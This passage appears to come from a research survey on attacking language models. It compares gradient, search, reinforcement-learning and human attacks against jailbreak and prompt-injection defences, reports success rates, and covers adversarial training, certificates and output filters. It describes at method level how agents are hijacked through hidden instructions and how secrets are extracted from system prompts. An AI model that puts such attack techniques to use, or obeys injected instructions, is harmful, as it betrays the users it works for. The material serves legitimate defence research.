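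Gradients therefore helped when an attack had to stay close to one original text, but query attacks came much closer to matching gradient attacks than they did on defended ImageNet classifiers. This is probably partly because a text has few words to search. TextFooler can measure the importance of every word in a 20-word review with 20 queries, while measuring the effect of every value in an ImageNet picture takes about 150,000. When Jin and colleagues made TextFooler replace random words instead of the most important ones, BERT kept 68.3% accuracy on short film reviews rather than 11.5%.

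All these success rates depend on whether the altered texts keep their meaning. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out that a reader can always tell two different texts apart, so text has no clear equivalent of an invisible change to an image. In one supposed success, TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "ride" to "motorbike" in a description of a film. When people rated whether TextFooler's changes preserved meaning, the average was 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant "agree". When Morris and colleagues tightened the similarity limits to match human judgement and added a grammar check, TextFooler's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

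*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) reached a similar conclusion. Human raters gave only about a quarter of TextFooler's word changes a score above "somewhat agree" for preserving meaning. Jin and colleagues' raters were more favourable, giving original and altered film reviews the same label 92% of the time. A word change can alter what a review says but leave it just as positive or negative, so a classifier that changes its label has still made an error.

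Morris and colleagues also found that loose limits had distorted comparisons between search methods. TextFooler had a higher reported success rate than an older attack based on a genetic algorithm, but the older attack's search did better when both used the same limits.

### Whether jailbreaks need artificial limits

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for limiting attackers. A limit can represent a real restriction, such as the need to avoid detection, and it can make a test informative when an unlimited attacker would always win. The second reason matters less for language models, because automatic attacks often fail even with no limit. But this also means Carlini and colleagues' check for faulty image attacks doesn't work for jailbreaks, since an unlimited jailbreak may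 fail either because the model is robust or because the search was poor.

Rando and colleagues discuss a possible replacement for the ball that limits changes to an image, such as allowing only a prefix of fixed length or a bounded number of changes to a sentence. Everyone would then search the same set of inputs, so differences in success would depend more on the search methods. The objection is that real attackers would ignore the rule. A short-prefix limit, for example, would prevent them from translating the request, rewording it or spreading it over several messages. On this view, researchers have largely avoided such toy problems because they want to tackle real security, and that goal justifies the greater difficulty.

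Rando and colleagues reply that studying real vulnerabilities and advancing scientific understanding are both good reasons for research, but that researchers should make clear which they are pursuing. Showing that a deployed model gives dangerous help can be valuable without a precise definition of harm. For scientific understanding, they prefer narrow, formal problems, and argue that researchers who can't make progress on those have little hope of making progress on the broader problem. They concede that even the pixel-ball problem remains unsolved after a decade. Schwinn and colleagues also recommend measurable sub-problems, including separate tests for different kinds of harm, alongside broader assessments.

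A jailbreak found under a narrow rule still matters outside it, since a real attacker can submit the same prompt. But a defense that works under such a rule may not work against attackers who ignore it, just as R2D2's training against GCG suffixes protected it much less against rewritten requests than against suffixes. The perplexity rule avoids part of this problem because it permits both kinds of attack, and a provider could enforce it. However, the attacker can still try any fluent argument, so the set of possible jailbreaks remains too large to search thoroughly.

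## Gradient, learned, search and human attacks on twelve defences

An attacker who can write any text doesn't need the target's gradients to get past most published defences for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences using gradients, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human competitors. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the papers that introduced those defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. But the researchers tried gradients on only one of the 12, so we can't learn much from their results about how much gradients can help.

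### The attackers and the defences

The gradient attack was the original GCG. In the reinforcement learning attack, an attacker model with no safety training writes a text, receives the target's response and a score, and tries again for five rounds. After many sessions, training adjusts the attacker model's weights so that it writes more texts like the successful ones. This training uses the attacker model's gradients, not the target's.

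The search attack keeps a pool of candidate texts. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes variations on them, the target responds, and a critic model grades the result from 1 to 10. Each search was limited to 800 queries. The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the target's actions as it worked.

Two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly target jailbreaks. The others target prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that a model reads while working for someone else. Most of the prompt injection tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which a program checks whether the model carried out the hidden instruction.

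| Kind of defence | Defence | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | RPO | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Changes to the prompt | RPO | Gradients | 96% |
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting | Search | 99% |
| Changes to the prompt | Prompt Sandwiching | Search | 95% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
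| Training on attacks | Meta SecAlign | Search | 96% |
| Separate detector | PromptGuard | Search | 94% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI | Search | 90% |
| Separate detector | Model Armor | Search | 90% |
| Separate detector | PIGuard | Search | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | Search | 89% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Reinforcement learning | over 80% |

The search attack results are for Gemini 2.5 Pro with each defence added, except for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model. The Data Sentinel figure is the model's accuracy on the task the attacker wanted it to do.

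The search succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Pro every time without a defence, and changing the prompt made almost no difference. On GPT-5 Mini, it succeeded 75% of the time without a defence and 47% with Spotlighting. A fixed attack that comes with AgentDojo never worked on GPT-5 Mini, so a developer who tested only that attack would have thought the model immune. The detectors Protect AI and PIGuard each cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

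### What the results show about gradients

The two attacks can be compared directly only on RPO, where they did about equally well. Both success rates are so close to 100% that the gap of two percentage points can't rank them, and the budgets weren't matched. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence would break, not how efficiently, so they chose whichever attack they thought most likely to work. The other 11 defences therefore lack gradient results because the researchers expected other attacks to work better, not because gradient attacks were tested and failed. Still, several of the researchers had long experience of breaking image defences with gradients. They call current gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work directly in text.

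The reinforcement learning attacks on RPO and Circuit Breakers also used more information than an ordinary user of a chat service has, because their score included how likely the target was to produce a chosen harmful text. The results show that an attacker can succeed without gradients, but not that the replies alone would have been enough.

One successful attack without gradients proves that they aren't necessary against a given defence. To show that gradients add nothing, researchers would have to give a strong gradient attack the same targets and resources and find that it does no better. Two papers from 2026 come closer to this test, and their results support different conclusions.

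Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) compared several prompt injection attacks on two small open models in *Learning to Inject*. Their own attack, AutoInject, trains a small attacker model by reinforcement learning. Another language model judges whether each new attempt looks more promising than the best so far, so the attacker model can learn even when every attempt fails.

| Attack | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
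|---|---|---|
| Plain hidden instruction | 11.2% | 6.7% |
| GCG | 23.0% | 20.2% |
| Random changes, keeping improvements | 30.0% | 26.3% |
| TAP | 36.6% | not tested |
| Evolutionary search | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| AutoInject | 42.5% | 35.0% |

GCG did worse than every other optimised attack, even though it used the models' weights. The paper describes the query budgets as equivalent, but it takes the GCG and TAP results from an earlier thesis. GCG was also at a disadvantage because it is designed to make the model open with a phrase of agreement, while a prompt injection has to trigger one particular action with the right details, such as sending an email to the right address. Its poor result here is therefore weak evidence about jailbreaks.

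*Claudini* (2026) suggests that Nasr and colleagues, who used GCG unmodified, may have underestimated gradients. In that study, researchers gave AI coding agents a library of 33 published attacks, most of which use gradients, and had the agents write better ones under a fixed limit on computation. The best new gradient attacks forced the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign to output a chosen word in 100% of tests, compared with 82% for the best earlier attack after automatic tuning. The agents mostly combined and tuned existing ideas, so published gradient attacks had been performing well below what was possible. However, *Claudini* doesn't compare its attacks with an attacker model that rewrites prompts.

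Ranking attacks across papers by their success rates against Meta SecAlign would be misleading because the tests differed. The evolutionary search succeeded 96% of the time, AutoInject 22% and the new gradient attacks 100%. But the search ran on a sample of AgentDojo tasks and AutoInject on the hardest ones, while the gradient attacks only had to produce a single word. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that such comparisons are meaningful only if the rates estimate comparable quantities. Researchers have to specify what counts as success, which harmful goals they are sampling, what the attacker may do, and how they combine repeated attempts into one result.

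### People against automated attacks

How researchers combine attempts matters most when they compare people with machines. Nasr and colleagues had results for both the search and the competition on 29 scenarios, each pairing a task with a model and a defence. At least one person succeeded on every scenario, while the search succeeded on 69%.

The 100% is the human attackers' combined success rate, which counts a scenario as broken if any one of them succeeded. If 50 people each had an independent 10% chance on a scenario, at least one would succeed 99.5% of the time. The best individual who tried all 29 scenarios succeeded on 75%, only about two more scenarios than the search, and the search beat the other two people who tried them all. The search had only one run per scenario, and the researchers expect that several independent runs would have helped it considerably. People may still be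 better attackers, but the gap between an expert and the search was much smaller than the 31-point gap between the whole group and the search.

Pooling can also hide a defence's effect. In one of the competition's challenges, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning on, but only 0.4% did when MELON protected it. If every submission had the same independent chance, an attacker would need about 20 tries for a 90% chance of succeeding at least once without MELON, and about 575 with it. A crowd can easily make 575 attempts, but a lone attacker might be noticed before making that many. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of successful submissions rose from 28.8% to 43.7% with Spotlighting, so the same measure shows no benefit from that defence. Each challenge covered a single task, so neither result should be generalised.

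*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the model take a harmful action and hide this from the user. Here too, most attempts failed, but people broke every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, a 90% chance of at least one success would take about 460 tries on Claude Opus 4.5 and 26 on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

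In other studies, automated attacks succeeded more often than human ones. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a study of 214,271 attempts by 1,674 participants, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model that OpenAI trained with about as much computation as it uses for the reinforcement learning stage of its main models. Wallace and colleagues tested it on scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. An ordinary GPT-5.5 that wrote one attack without testing it did about as well as people had. GPT-Red, which could test drafts on the target, did far better. Like the search and reinforcement learning attacks of 2025, it had no access to the target's weights, though it often saw output probabilities. Wallace and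 colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

### Training without a worst case

Without a perturbation ball, defenders lose the clear target that adversarial training has on images. That training looks for model weights θ that make the following quantity small, averaged over the training pictures:

max L(f_θ(x′), y), over all x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε

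The maximum is the loss on the worst picture in the ball around x. Projected gradient descent quickly finds a picture with a high enough loss, and developers repeat the search as the model changes. Nasr and colleagues stress that training on a fixed set of altered pictures had failed, and that image models gained meaningful robustness only when attacks were optimised afresh during training. That robustness covered only the kind of attack used in training.

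For a jailbreak, the corresponding maximum is over every possible prompt:

max J(M_θ(p), r), over all p in T\*

No known method finds this maximum reliably. A developer can train on a set S of known attacks, but the maximum over S can be 0 while the maximum over T\* is still 1, meaning that the model refuses every known attack but still answers an unknown one. A larger S doesn't necessarily help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reports that training on more prompt injections left AI agents easier to hijack, and that a bigger collection may repeat the same attack.

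Rando and colleagues mention that developers can restore the ball of allowed perturbations by making small changes to the model's internal state during training instead of to the prompt. Gradients work well on this continuous state. But developers don't know which prompts produce the states inside the ball, so they can't tell from robustness within it which jailbreaks will fail.

OpenAI uses an attacker that keeps learning in place of the missing worst case. During training, the attacker, GPT-Red, earned a reward for each valid attack, while the defending models were rewarded for resisting attacks and still finishing their tasks. Wallace and colleagues found that defenders became more robust when the attacker learned alongside them than when it stayed fixed. An attacker trained against only one defender often settled on a narrow set of attacks, so they trained it against many.

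OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts on the new model, and the human attacks from the competition all failed. This is strong progress against known kinds of attack. But the human attacks were written for older models, and GPT-Red had supplied the training examples, so an attacker that works differently might do better. On attacks and kinds of task that the researchers had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the time. These tests were deliberately hard, and some of the failures may be grading errors.

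### Proofs and standard tests

A ball also makes it possible to prove that a classifier is robust around a particular picture. Take a linear classifier that chooses between two labels according to whether its score s(x) is above or below zero. If no pixel value can change by more than ε, the score can change by at most

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

If s(x) is further from zero than this bound, no picture in the ball can get the other label. Researchers call such a proof a certificate. It covers attacks that nobody has thought of, and it doesn't depend on how well anyone searched. Certificates for deep networks need more complicated mathematics, but they also start from a limit on how much the input can change. Without a limit, the bound becomes infinite. A certificate against jailbreaks would have to cover every prompt, or a smaller set that real attackers could avoid by using other prompts.

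The third loss is a fast standard test, since language models have no equivalent of AutoAttack. Nasr and colleagues note that simple gradient attacks broke image defences far more effectively than any person could. Automated attacks on language models are slow and need careful tuning, and Nasr and colleagues warn that surviving them is necessary for robustness but doesn't prove it.

In results from 2026, attack success depends heavily on whether the attacker adapts. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports that the main techniques from four earlier attack papers failed in all 40 tests on leading models. It also cites Anthropic's own figures for attacks through a web browser, which succeeded in 49.36% of scenarios with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but 1.29% with Sonnet 4.6. Yet in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an attacker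 model that revised its approach over many rounds got Sonnet 4.6 to reveal all three secrets in its instructions. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro revealed theirs within ten rounds. The two papers' results don't conflict, because keeping a secret is a different task from resisting a malicious web page, but the first paper's results would be a poor guide to the second's.

Reinforcement learning has become a common way to build adaptive attackers. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained such an attacker with access only to the target's outputs, and it beat seven other attacks across 13 benchmarks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that every type of defence it tested did worse against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones.

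Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but argue that this is progress against typical attacks and that resistance to the worst ones has barely improved. Their claim is hard to check without a reliable way to find the worst attack.

### Blocking the output

One reply is that if the harm is in the answer, defenders could check every answer and block the bad ones without having to search the prompts.

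Checking a model's output works well when the forbidden content is easy to recognise. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* covers nine set-ups, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that succeeded was ordinary program code that checked each response before the user saw it, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. But the developer knew exactly what the secrets were, whereas dangerous instructions can take too many forms to list in advance.

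Recognising harmful answers in general requires another model, which an attacker can also try to fool. A strict filter also blocks legitimate answers. Rando and colleagues point out that if the filter resembles the judge that scores the attacks in testing, both will miss the same harmful answers, and the defence will look almost perfect.

Developers can also look inside the model for signs that it is forming a harmful answer. Circuit Breakers takes a similar approach, training the model to disrupt its internal state when it starts to produce harmful content. The reinforcement learning attack still succeeded against it every time. Rando and colleagues had reason to expect such failures, because similar detectors for altered images had looked promising until researchers designed attacks against them.

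Developers can defend more firmly against prompt injection by limiting what the model does instead of what it reads. In a "plan-then-execute" system, the model lists its actions before it opens any untrusted material, so hidden instructions can't add new ones. Nasr and colleagues left these systems out because their attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. These systems are less flexible, because the model can't change its plan in response to what it reads. The method doesn't work against jailbreaks, because the attacker is the user who sets the task and the harm is in the answer itself.
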